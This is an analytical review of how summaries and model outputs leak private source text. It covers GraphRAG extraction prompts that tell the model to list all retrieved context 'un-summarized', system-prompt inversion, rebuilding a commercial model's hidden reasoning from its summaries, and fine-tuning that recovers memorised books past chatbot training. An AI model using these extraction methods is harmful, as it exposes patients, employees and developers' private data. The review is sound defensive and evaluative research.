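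Fine-tuning to hide race trains two models against each other. One learns to predict the patient's race from a vector inside the summariser. The summariser learns to write good summaries while changing that vector to make the predictions less accurate. A setting controls how much weight the second objective gets.

With a mild setting, the training reduced the accuracy of guesses about race from that vector to chance, but the text of the summaries still revealed about as much as before. Both classifiers were slightly less accurate after ordinary fine-tuning, which made no attempt to hide race. With a strong setting, the clinical classifier's accuracy fell almost to chance, but the summaries also lost most of their medical content. The simpler classifier was still right 28.7% of the time on these summaries, whereas a hospital that tested only the clinical classifier would have concluded that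 the clues were nearly gone.

### Summarising as a defence

Some designers add a summarising step to protect private text that a language model handles, because a summary leaves things out. The adversary is a user who asks the system questions to try to make it output the private text.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) tested whether summarizing the notes that an AI agent keeps between sessions reduces leaks. The researchers planted a canary, a unique made-up string, in the notes and tried to get the agent to reveal it. With the raw notes, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, revealed the canary at a rate of about 0.83. Condensing the notes to key facts cut this to about 0.27, and shortening them to a single sentence made little further difference. With GPT-4o-mini, the single-sentence version reduced the rate to about 0.02 because that model tended to remove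 the string.

Private facts about people are harder for a summariser to drop than canaries. They are often the most relevant information in the text, while a canary is a random string unrelated to anything an agent needs to remember.

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the defence on medical conversations. They built some question-answering systems from 5,000 dialogues between patients and doctors, and others from 5,000 emails of the energy company Enron. In one of the systems, Microsoft's GraphRAG, a language model first turns the documents into a graph of people, illnesses and other entities, and the relationships between them. The graph includes a short description of each entity and relationship. When a user asks a question, the system looks up the relevant parts of the graph and passes them to a model, which writes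 the answer.

The attack is a single message with two parts. The first part directs the search. In a targeted attack, it requests specific information, as in "I want some information about" followed by a disease. In an untargeted attack, it is a short piece of random web text, which makes the system retrieve more or less arbitrary parts of the graph. The second part instructs the model to list everything the system retrieved, with complete and "un-summarized" descriptions.

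In a targeted attack on the medical system, using only "Please repeat all the context" revealed 0.9% of the retrieved entities, compared with 68.6% for the researchers' own command. They think the plain request failed because the model tends to summarise what it has retrieved unless the user insists otherwise, so summarising by default already stops a careless attacker.

| GraphRAG with the Qwen-Turbo model, no defence | Retrieved entities revealed | Retrieved relationships revealed |
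|---|---|---|
| Medical dialogues, targeted | 68.6% | 72.3% |
| Medical dialogues, untargeted | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| Enron emails, targeted | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Enron emails, untargeted | 68.3% | 67.4% |

In the untargeted attack on the emails, the system repeated 5,906 passages word for word. Only 109 came from the emails themselves. The rest came from summary-like descriptions that a language model had written while building the graph, including one that gave an employee's mobile phone number. Organising the emails into a graph of facts had made those facts easier to steal. The targeted attack on the emails extracted 727 items such as phone numbers and email addresses, compared with 48 from a standard system that searched the emails directly.

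Liu and colleagues then used the medical dialogues to test adding a summarising step between the search and the answer. One version of the summariser copied out the relevant sentences, and the other rewrote the key points in its own words. Both versions reduced the leakage of entities and relationships in untargeted attacks, and rewriting worked better. Neither version reduced the amount of targeted information that leaked in targeted attacks, and the exposure of related entities and relationships sometimes increased. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

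The difference arises because the summariser is given the user's question and told to keep whatever helps answer it. If an adversary asks about a particular disease, the summariser discards unrelated material and passes on a condensed version of what the adversary wanted. The model that writes the answer then has less unrelated text to use.

Summarising itself may also explain less of the success against untargeted attacks than it seems to. Both versions told the summariser to reply that there was no relevant content if the retrieved text didn't fit the question. Random web text rarely has anything to do with a medical dialogue, so the summariser may often have passed on nothing. A simple relevance filter would do the same, and the researchers tested one. Making it stricter reduced leakage but worsened the answers to real medical questions. At a high setting, the system retrieved almost nothing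 for most questions and had to answer from the model's general knowledge.

They also tried adding a warning to each query, such as not to generate sensitive content, but it made only a slight difference and hardly changed the extraction of targeted details from the emails. Huang and colleagues' privacy prompt was much better at preventing outright disclosure, but the people who read those replies had done nothing to provoke a leak. An instruction can prevent accidental disclosure and still fail when a user gives the model a more specific instruction to the contrary.

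A hospital faces the same problem if it lets staff request summaries by asking questions. Someone who asks which psychiatric drugs Maria Lopez has taken will get a summary that mentions lithium, because leaving it out would make the summary wrong. Before the summariser receives the question, the hospital has to decide whether that person is allowed to know the answer.

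## Models trained to write the source back from a summary

An adversary can train a model to guess the details that a summary leaves out. Such a model, called an *inversion model*, takes an output, here the summary, and writes the input that probably produced it. Researchers have built inversion models mainly to recover the prompts behind chatbot answers, and in one case to rebuild a model's hidden reasoning from a summary of that reasoning.

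### How an adversary trains an inversion model

The adversary in the hospital example has summaries but no records to train on. The usual way round this has four steps:

1. Collect texts that resemble the hospital's records, such as published case reports.
2. Have a *surrogate model*, one that the adversary controls, summarise each text in the style of the hospital's summaries.
3. Train another model on the pairs, with the summary as the input and the full text as the desired output.
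4. Give the trained model the hospital's real summaries.

For texts $D_i$ with summaries $S_i$, the training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the full texts as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(D_i \mid S_i)$$

This is how developers train a summariser, with the two texts swapped.

The model learns what records of this kind usually look like and how the summariser rewords them. Suppose the summariser turns sertraline into "an antidepressant" but lithium into "a psychiatric drug". Most people who read that Maria Lopez stopped a psychiatric drug would probably guess an antidepressant, because those are the most common. A model trained on enough pairs would learn that this summariser writes "an antidepressant" for those drugs, so "a psychiatric drug" makes lithium more likely. This inference works only if the surrogate rewords drug names the same way as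 the hospital's summariser.

Given the Lopez summary, such a model might write "Susan Miller, 45, was admitted on Monday with chest pain after stopping her lithium." The drug is a sound inference from the summary, but the model fills in the name, age and day with plausible values because it has to write something there.

### Recovering prompts from a model's output

The method comes from research on *prompts*, the texts that people give to a language model. Companies often put a hidden *system prompt* in front of what the user types, and competitors may want to copy it. As with a summary, the adversary sees the model's output and wants to recover the input.

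*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token, which are more informative than text. Some services let customers see them. When the team replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts, the probabilities were still slightly different much later in the text. Most of the lasting difference was in tokens the model was very unlikely to choose. The researchers then trained a small model to turn the probabilities back into the prompt. For the chat version of Llama 2, it recovered 23% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 58 out of 100. A similar model that saw only a text output recovered none exactly and had a BLEU of 26.

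A reader of summaries sees only text, not the model's probabilities, and so has less information to work with. To compensate, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, collected 64 outputs for each prompt. Their method, output2prompt, scored about as well as the attack that uses probabilities and needed 30,000 training prompts, compared with more than two million for that attack.

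Later methods need fewer outputs. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, use the target model to write the reconstruction and train only a component that translates outputs into a form it can use. This requires a copy of the target's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, need only text from the target model. They had it generate a large amount of text, reversed the order of the tokens and trained a new model on the result. The new model learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one, so it can start from a response and generate the prompt backwards.

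| Study | What the adversary has | Hidden text | BLEU | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | Prompts of up to 64 tokens | 58.3 | 23.4% |
| Morris and colleagues | One text output | Prompts of up to 64 tokens | 25.6 | 0% |
| output2prompt | 64 text outputs | Prompts of up to 64 tokens | 56.8 | 21.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | One text output and the model's weights | User prompts | 41.8 | 10.4% |
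| Ye and colleagues | Eight text outputs and the model's weights | Longer system prompts | 24.3 | 0.4% |
| Suhail and colleagues | One text output | Prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens | 63.1 | – |

The rows use different prompts and target models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last cell is empty because *PTP* reports an "exact" score of 64.8, which is higher than its token F1 of 63.6. If "exact" means the share of prompts recovered in full, it can't be higher than the token F1, because each of those prompts would have a perfect F1.

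All these methods do worse when their training data doesn't match the target. Suhail and colleagues trained a model to invert responses from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. When they tested the same kind of inversion model on responses from Llama 2, its BLEU fell from 63 to 17, although the embeddings of the original and reconstructed prompts stayed close (cosine similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.84). Ye and colleagues moved their trained component to other target models and then tried it on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. BLEU fell from 27 to 11 with one target and from 40 to 30 with another. An adversary who doesn't know which model writes the hospital's summaries, or what the hospital's records look like, should expect similar losses.

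*PTP* also includes a check that an adversary could run without the source. The researchers fed each reconstructed prompt back into the target model and compared the new response with the original one. For summaries, an adversary could summarise the reconstruction and compare the result with the original summary. A mismatch suggests that the reconstruction is wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that it is right. The note about Susan Miller, for example, would produce much the same summary as the one about Maria Lopez. Ye and colleagues give a more extreme example, the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which a model answers identically.

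### What several outputs add

Models choose their words partly at random, so a single output can mislead a reader about the prompt. In an example from output2prompt, the hidden prompt was a question about which of three energy sources was nonrenewable, with the options listed without letters. One response gave the answer as "(D) Coal", which suggests four lettered options. Two other responses named coal without a letter, and one of them began "Of the options given". A reader who sees all three can tell that the prompt was a multiple-choice question and that the model probably made up the letter.

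The benefit of collecting more outputs levels off. Output2prompt improved steadily up to 64 outputs per prompt, but going to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7 and slightly lowered cosine similarity. This may be partly because the inversion model was trained on 64 outputs at a time, but there is also a limit in principle. An adversary with any number of summaries of one record can learn at most how likely the summariser was to write each possible summary. If the day of admission never affects the wording, a thousand drafts won't reveal that Lopez came in on a Tuesday. But if the summariser writes "a mood stabiliser" in one draft out of ten, ten drafts will probably let the adversary narrow the drug to a much smaller class.

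Answers to different questions can reveal more than repeated answers to the same one. To recover the system prompts of chatbot apps, output2prompt used requests that don't individually look like attacks: for each app, 16 sentences describing itself, 16 example questions, 16 situations in which to use it and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT.

Making the wording more random is a weak defence. Ye and colleagues raised the target model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.5 to 2.0. The BLEU of their reconstructions fell only from 35 to 30.

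### Why short prompts are easier than long documents

These results may not carry over to a 600-word medical record. In the output2prompt experiments, the adversary had up to 4,096 tokens of output (64 responses of 64 tokens) from which to recover a prompt of at most 64 tokens. With an 80-word summary of a 600-word record, the adversary would have to recover far more text than it was given.

Exact recovery also becomes harder as the text gets longer. A model that gets each token right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would recover about 27% of 64-token prompts without a mistake, which is roughly what the best attacks in the table achieve. A 600-word record is about 800 tokens long, and at the same accuracy the model would reproduce it perfectly about once in ten million attempts.

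*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length directly. Its program, SODA, adjusts a candidate input until the target model produces the observed output. This requires the target model's weights but no trained inversion model. The inputs were random strings of tokens, and SODA had access to the full next-token probabilities.

| Target model | 1 token | 4 tokens | 6 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
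|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 100% | 99.4% | 95.9% | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.9% | 71.4% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 74.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% | 0% |

Random strings are harder to recover than ordinary sentences. SODA's average success over all ten lengths was 96% on children's stories like those the smallest model was trained on, and 80% on random strings. Success declines with length partly because the search runs out of time, so a faster program could do better with the same information. But without the probabilities, success on the random strings fell from 80% to under 4%.

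The same paper includes a privacy test on 5,000 made-up chat messages of 15 to 24 tokens, which contained details such as passwords and ID numbers. SODA recovered none of the messages exactly and found 139 private tokens, less than 1% of the total. Skapars and colleagues conclude that only an adversary with a large collection of outputs would be a threat. Private details are particularly hard for this kind of attack to recover because nothing in the language makes one ID number more likely than another.

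When the original text is longer, models recover less of its wording but can still recover its meaning. Ye and colleagues recovered fewer of the phrases in long system prompts than in user prompts, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored the reconstructed system prompts 94 out of 100, compared with 74 for the user prompts. However, the adversary had eight outputs for each system prompt, from queries designed for this kind of attack. GPT-3.5 had also written all the system prompts from short descriptions of apps, so they were probably similar to one another, which makes a good overall match easier.

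### Rebuilding hidden reasoning from its summary

The reasoning study by Zhang and colleagues is the measured case most similar to reconstructing a private document from its summary. The hidden text is a model's chain of reasoning, called a *trace*, and the adversary sees a summary of it.

The researchers chose DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as the target because they needed to read its traces to score the reconstructions. They used 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic for training and another 10,000 for the attack. The surrogate was a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they call R1-Weak. R1 scores 87% on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems, and R1-Weak scores 33%.

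Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, summarised the surrogate's traces. Its instructions asked for three to six short sections in the first person, in imitation of OpenAI's summaries. A second copy of Qwen became the inversion model. It received the question $x$, the final answer $y$ and the summary $b$, and learned to produce the trace $t$ by minimising

$$-\log p(t \mid x, y, b)$$

The researchers also trained a version without $b$, a control that most studies of inversion lack.

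GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model that the study also attacked, writes summaries about a quarter as long as its hidden reasoning. The summaries in the R1 test were proportionally shorter, with a median length of 537 tokens, compared with an average of 6,131 for the traces. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Training of the inversion model | Summary given? | Output length (tokens) | BLEU | Token F1 | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
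|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | Yes | 979 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 15.7 | 17.6 |
| None, only a prompt | No | 1,040 | 3.3 | 37.6 | 28.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| On traces from R1-Weak | Yes | 4,972 | 16.6 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 29.7 | 24.8 |
| On traces from R1-Weak | No | 5,434 | 11.5 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 21.9 | 21.7 |
| On traces from R1 itself | Yes | 5,767 | 26.6 | 64.4 | 66.8 | 40.5 | 29.2 |
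| On traces from R1 itself | No | 6,021 | 25.1 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 38.9 | 28.0 |

The paper's text and table disagree about the token F1 of the model trained on R1's traces with summaries. The table has 64.42 and the text 58.00. By the table, the summary added seven points, and by the text less than one. (The two also give slightly different values for ROUGE-L, 29.17 and 29.01.)

In the realistic attack, which uses the weak surrogate, the version given no summaries reached 69% of the BLEU score, 84% of the ROUGE-1 and 93% of the token F1 of the version given them. It still had the question and the answer, which often includes a worked solution, so much of the mathematics in the trace was available to it. It had also learned the style of such traces, including phrases like "Wait, let me check" and repeated returns to the same step.

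Good training data mattered more than the summary. A model trained on R1's own traces reached a BLEU of 25.1 without any summaries, while the model that had summaries but was trained on R1-Weak's traces reached 16.6. Even R1-Weak's traces were unusually good training data, because its developers had trained it on R1's output and it already wrote in a similar style. An adversary attacking a commercial model may have no such closely related model to get training data from.

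The untrained model scored low partly because it wrote so little. Its outputs averaged 979 tokens, compared with 6,131 for the real traces, which limited its ROUGE-1 to roughly 28, and it scored 26.8. This estimate is rough because it uses average lengths, but it suggests that training helped largely by making the output long enough. The table doesn't include traces that the surrogate wrote on its own about the same questions. Their scores would show how much a fresh attempt shares with R1's trace.

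Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap scores understate what the summaries add, and their main experiment supports this. They trained *student models* on the reconstructed traces and then tested the students.

| Traces used to train the Qwen2.5-7B student | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1-Weak's own | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Reconstructed without summaries | 66.4% | 29.7% |
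| Reconstructed with summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Both reconstructed rows use R1-Weak as the surrogate. On JEEBench, training on traces reconstructed with the summaries raised the student's score by 8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for traces reconstructed without them. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the summaries only prevented the training from lowering the student's score. The summaries helped less, and less consistently, when R1 was its own surrogate. In that setting, a second student, based on Llama, scored higher on MATH500 without summaries (62.0%) than with them (59.2%).

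The attack on GPT-5.4 mini gave a similar result. With R1 as the surrogate, summaries improved the students' scores in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.2 points. Withholding the summaries would therefore weaken the attack but not stop it. Collecting 10,000 answers and summaries cost $173. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how closely the reconstructions resemble GPT-5.4 mini's real reasoning.

Reconstructed traces can train a student model without closely resembling the originals, but resemblance matters a great deal when the source is a private document. When R1 was its own surrogate, the Qwen student scored higher in mathematics after training on traces reconstructed without summaries (74.1%) than on R1's real traces (72.2%), apparently because the real traces contain dead ends. A reconstructed medical record can't improve on the original in this way. If Lopez was taking lithium, an account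 of how she stopped taking sertraline is wrong, even if it is well written.

One of the paper's examples shows how a reconstruction can reproduce style and content to different degrees. The problem is to find how many soldiers to add to a platoon so that it divides evenly into groups of 7 and groups of 12. According to the summary, the model wrote the unknown number as $7a + 5$ and solved for $a$. The untrained Qwen's version repeats the summary's headings and includes this step, but doesn't sound much like a model thinking aloud. The printed parts of the trained model's version sound authentic and check platoons of 2, 86 and 170 soldiers, but they don't include the $7a + 5$ step, which may be in the omitted middle.

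The training itself offers a more direct way to measure what the summary adds. An inversion model assigns a probability to every possible trace, including the real one. Comparing the version that sees summaries with the version that doesn't gives an estimate in bits:

$$\hat I = \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid x, y, b)}{p(t \mid x, y)}$$

This estimates how much information the summary adds beyond the question and answer, as long as both models predict well. It doesn't require sampling reconstructions, and a shared topic or familiar style can't inflate it because both models benefit from them. The study reports overlap and student accuracy instead.

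### Writing a consultation from a clinical note

Medical researchers have built systems that use language models to write conversations that could have led to a given clinical note. This closely resembles inversion, but the purpose is harmless. The conversations are used to train software that turns recorded consultations into notes, because privacy laws make real consultations hard to obtain.

*UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition entry for this task. One copy of ChatGPT played the doctor and another the patient. In each round, the doctor asked about up to four medical terms from the note, and the patient answered from the note. Another copy checked that the conversation covered everything important. *NoteChat* (2023) developed the idea further, with separate modules to plan the conversation, act it out and polish it.

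Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025), in *MedSynth*, trained Llama-3-8B directly to produce a conversation from its note, which makes their work the closer parallel to an inversion attack. For training they used more than 10,000 pairs of notes and conversations that GPT-4o wrote, covering about 2,000 diagnoses. They tested the model on ACI-Bench, a collection of consultations acted out by medical experts and lay people. Its conversations average about 1,300 tokens and its notes about 490, more than a third as long.

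| System | Data scored | BLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt, as tested by Wang and colleagues | MEDIQA-Chat | 5.9 | 53.3 | 20.2 | 24.1 |
| Doctor and patient agents, Wang and colleagues | MEDIQA-Chat | 6.1 | 56.5 | 19.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama trained on 67 ACI-Bench pairs, Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues | ACI-Bench | 8 | 37 | 14 | 18 |
| Llama trained on 57 MedSynth pairs | ACI-Bench | 9 | 51 | 19 | 23 |
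| Llama trained on 10,035 MedSynth pairs | ACI-Bench | 9 | 51 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama trained on MedSynth and ACI-Bench pairs | ACI-Bench | 14 | 54 | 24 | 26 |

The reference conversations are role-played, and we found no scores against recordings of real consultations. Actors may stay closer to the facts in the note than real patients would.

A ROUGE-1 above 50 with a BLEU around 10 means the generated conversations share many words with the originals but use them in different phrases. Increasing the training set from 57 MedSynth pairs to 10,035 changed none of the four scores. The training seems to have taught the model mainly what a consultation looks like and how long it should be, which takes few examples, so an adversary would probably not need a large set of practice records.

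Neither paper compares a generated conversation with a different patient's conversation with a doctor, so it is unclear how much of the overlap depends on the note. Wang and colleagues report a narrower measure, the share of diseases, drugs, devices and procedures in the reference conversation that also appear in the generated one. Their agents recovered 51%, GPT-4 46% and ChatGPT 36%. A clinical note is supposed to record these things, so recovering about half is a modest result for an adversary who has the whole note.

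Invented details can also be useful in these systems' output. The model that polished the MedSynth conversations was instructed to add small talk, which makes training data more realistic. In a reconstruction, every invented remark about the weather or the patient's grandchildren would be an error. A system built to recover the source would leave out such remarks, so the scores don't show the best that an adversary could do.

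### The missing test on private documents

A direct test would summarise unpublished private documents, have an inversion model rebuild them from the summaries alone, and score the results against the originals. A brief search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no such test, though one may exist under another description.

The closest experiments use altered texts that keep much more of the original than a summary does. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* trains GPT-2 medium, an older and fairly small model, to rebuild users' private prompts from paraphrases. It also tests rebuilding them from versions in which a program has replaced each token with a randomly chosen one, usually of similar meaning. A paraphrase is meant to preserve the whole message, so the model has much less to fill in than it would with a summary.

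*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attack on documents protected by similar word-by-word replacement, which needs no training. The adversary knows the replacement method and its settings, and has three texts of the same kind as the target. The adversary runs the method on these three, shows a language model the original and altered versions side by side, and asks it to restore the target document in the same way. The attack relies on contextual vulnerability, the paper's term for the traces of the original that word-by-word replacement leaves in the surrounding words. A summariser that rewrites the whole text leaves fewer such traces, but an adversary could try the same three-example attack on summaries with almost no effort.

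A useful test would also need two controls. In the first, the inversion model would receive no summary, as in the reasoning study. In the second, it would receive another patient's summary, to show how well it scores by writing a typical record. The records should also contain made-up names and dates, as in the study by Hughes and colleagues, to rule out memorisation, since the model may have read published documents during training.

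## Recovery when the model has already seen the source

A language model memorises part of the text it trains on, and a summary of a memorised passage can lead the model to reproduce that passage. The output may then contain far more of the source than the summary does, because the model fills in the missing words from memory. This memory is side information, so the summary only needs enough detail to identify the right passage.

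Tests of reconstruction normally try to exclude this effect. A study of published books set out to produce it.

### Books rebuilt from summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into full text. The fine-tuning used other books by the same author for 30 of the test books, and only books by Haruki Murakami for the other 51. The test books were never part of the fine-tuning, so a long exact match had to come from the models' original training. Each model wrote 100 versions of every excerpt.

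In one case, DeepSeek reproduced about 400 words of a Joan Didion essay on self-respect almost exactly. The summary mentions crying into a paper bag and taking cold showers, but not the battle of Waterloo or formal dinners in the rain forest, which both appear in the output in Didion's own words. GPT-4o's version of a dinner party in Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's *Americanah* is less reliable. It invents a husband and children for one of the guests and then continues with about 200 words from the actual novel, and a reader without the book couldn't tell where the invention stops.

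To score whole books, the researchers defined *book memorization coverage*, or bmc@5. It takes four steps:

1. Find every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book.
2. Remove from each run any five-word phrase that was already in the prompt.
3. Keep what remains if it is still at least five words long.
4. Pool the runs from all the outputs and calculate the percentage of the book's words that they cover.

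| Text compared with the test book | Average bmc@5 |
|---|---|
| An unrelated book | 0.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o's versions of the test book | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuned models' versions of an unrelated book | 11.1 |
| Versions of the test book by models fine-tuned on the same author | 35.2 |
| Versions of the test book by models fine-tuned on Murakami | 48.5 |

The two rows with unrelated books are chance floors, which show the score a model can get with nothing to remember. The higher floor, 11.1, is the fairer one for fine-tuned models. It is higher than the score of ordinary GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had summaries of the right book. Fine-tuning probably taught the models to write more like novelists, and novels share many stock phrases.

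Ordinary GPT-4o followed the plots in its own words and never matched more than 26 words in a row. The fine-tuned models covered 85–90% of some books, and their longest matching run in a single output exceeded 460 words. GPT-4o scored 91.9 on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

The two rows cover different test books, so the higher average after training on Murakami doesn't mean that his books work better for training than an author's own. The Murakami row includes bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *A Game of Thrones*, and coverage was generally higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (the rank correlation was 0.70).

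Two further tests suggest that the fine-tuning restored access to text the models had already memorized. In the first, Liu and colleagues varied the fine-tuning text and tested the resulting models on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. The researchers attribute the difference to the models having seen Woolf's novels, but not the machine-written stories, in their original training. This is plausible, but those stories also use much simpler language than a novel, so style may account for part of the difference.

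The other test used Llama 3.1 405B because Meta released it both before and after the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The earlier version reached a bmc@5 of 92.0 and reproduced up to 2,680 words. The chatbot version scored 10.5 to 24.5 on the same books, but fine-tuning on Murakami raised its scores to between 49.7 and 80.3. Chatbot training had evidently hidden much of the text without removing it. An adversary who pastes a summary into an ordinary chatbot would therefore probably get a paraphrase, even if the model has memorised the source.

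### How much five-word matches prove

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine but argues that bmc@5 is not a valid measure of memorisation. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, because shorter matches can occur by chance. The bmc@5 score requires only five words, and it pools about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six count as covered. The software also splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two words.

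Cooper's other main objection is that the prompt may leak the text. The hospital note shows how this can happen even after the study's trimming step. If a model that never saw the note writes 100 versions from the summary, one of them is likely to say that a patient "was admitted on Tuesday with chest pain after quitting her medication." The first eight words of that quotation match the source. No five-word phrase among them occurs in the summary, so all eight count, and the note gets a score of 57. But six of the eight words were in the summary, and the model guessed the day.

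The study's results for single books show the same problem. All the figures below are for GPT-4o, and the last three columns are for the version fine-tuned on Murakami.

| Book | bmc@5, ordinary | bmc@5, fine-tuned | Longest run in one output (words) | Separate runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Acts* | 6.3 | 25.4 | 15 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2 | 43.0 | 17 | 0 |
| *The Client* | 7.7 | 47.2 | 20 | 0 |
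| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8 | 53.8 | 354 | 106 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3 | 72.3 | 425 | 551 |
| *Coraline* | 7.9 | 91.9 | 394 | 249 |

*The Client* and *Between the World and Me* have similar coverage, but only the second has runs long enough to show that the model memorised the text. A coverage score in the forties can therefore occur whether the model memorised a great deal of a book or very little.

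Across the models trained on Murakami, 77% of the covered words are in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% are in runs of 50 or more. If only runs of 50 or more counted, average coverage would fall from 48.5% to about 2.7%, and for the models trained on the same author it would fall from 35.2% to about 0.6%. Coverage of *Coraline* would still be 68.9%. The study shows extensive memorisation of some famous books, but the averages are much weaker evidence about a typical one.

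Cooper also writes that the study lacks negative controls. The two chance floors are negative controls, but neither uses summaries of a book too new for the models to have seen. Testing with such a book would show how high a fine-tuned model can score when it has the right names and events but no memory of the text. The result for *The Client* suggests that this score could be well above 11.

### Overlap between the summary and the source

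The summaries in this study kept much more of the source than a typical summary does. GPT-4o was instructed to mention the characters and follow the original order of the sentences, and its summaries contained an average of 57% of the names in each excerpt. The models may simply have rebuilt the text from these detailed summaries.

Liu and colleagues checked this with 73,170 cases, one for each combination of an excerpt and a fine-tuned model. In each case, they found the longest exact match between any of the 100 outputs and the book. They tested whether this match was longer when the summary shared more with its excerpt.

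| Overlap between summary and excerpt | Average | Correlation with the longest match |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 | +0.07 |
| Share of content words kept | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| Share of names kept | 0.57 | −0.02 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.66 | +0.06 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that overlap predicts the length of the match perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. Every value is within 0.09 of zero, and the highest accounts for less than 1% of the variation. These near-zero correlations are the strongest evidence that the long runs came from memory, because fuller summaries should have produced clearly longer matches if the models had been rebuilding text from them.

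This result doesn't settle the dispute about bmc@5, because the researchers correlated overlap with the longest match, not with coverage. They didn't test short matches, where leakage from the prompt is most likely. The summaries were also very similar in length and detail, so it's unclear whether a vague one-sentence summary would work as well. The prompt always named the author too, which gave the models a strong hint regardless of what the summary left out.

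Sometimes the models recalled a passage that the summary didn't describe. Of the runs longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from a different excerpt of the same book. The recalled excerpts tended to resemble the prompt, and were 4.4 times as likely as random ones to be among the 10% most similar to it. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt. If a model had memorised medical records, a summary of one patient's stay might therefore lead it to reproduce part of a similar patient's record, and the adversary could attribute that part to the wrong person.

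### Private text in the training data

A summary is probably less likely to recover a private document in this way, because most private documents are much harder for a model to memorise than a bestseller. Models memorise text better when it occurs many times in the training data, and a famous book exists online in many copies and quotations. A private letter might appear in the training data only once. A careful summary of a private document would also leave out the names that most of the book summaries kept.

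No experiment above used private text. The nearest evidence is in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (2024), where Pang, Lu and colleagues asked models to restore altered versions of texts that the models had probably or certainly seen in training. One way of altering the texts was random word-by-word replacement, where a lower $\varepsilon$ means more noise.

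Their texts included Enron emails, which became public after the company collapsed and are part of the training data of several open models. The researchers fine-tuned these models on 8,000 pairs of altered and original texts and tested them on 1,000 others. They counted a restoration as successful if it recovered at least one personal detail that the alteration had removed. "Personal detail" is a broad term here and covers any name, place, date, number or title, including an ordinal such as "second".

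The table shows the results at $\varepsilon = 12$, the mildest of the three main settings. The first three rows are for OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received instructions and an example but no fine-tuning.

| Model and text | Seen in training? | At least one detail restored | Removed details restored | Newly supplied details that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, Enron emails | Yes | 58.3% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
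| OPT, Wikipedia | Yes | 63.8% | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| OPT, other Wikipedia passages | No | 63.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| Claude, Wikipedia passages | Assumed | 94.0% | 56.4% | 54.7% |

The success rate overstates the attack's power. OPT restored at least one removed detail in 58.3% of the Enron emails, but it recovered only 17% of the removed details overall, and about four in five of the details it supplied were wrong. With more noise ($\varepsilon = 4$), it recovered less than 1% of the details in all three sets of text.

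In the two Wikipedia rows for OPT, the model did almost as well on passages it had never seen as on passages it had seen, so memory of the particular text contributed little. Pang and colleagues argue early in the paper that exposure in training explains the recovery, but they acknowledge when discussing limitations that they couldn't establish this. They couldn't test it for Claude and the other commercial models because the companies don't publish their training data.

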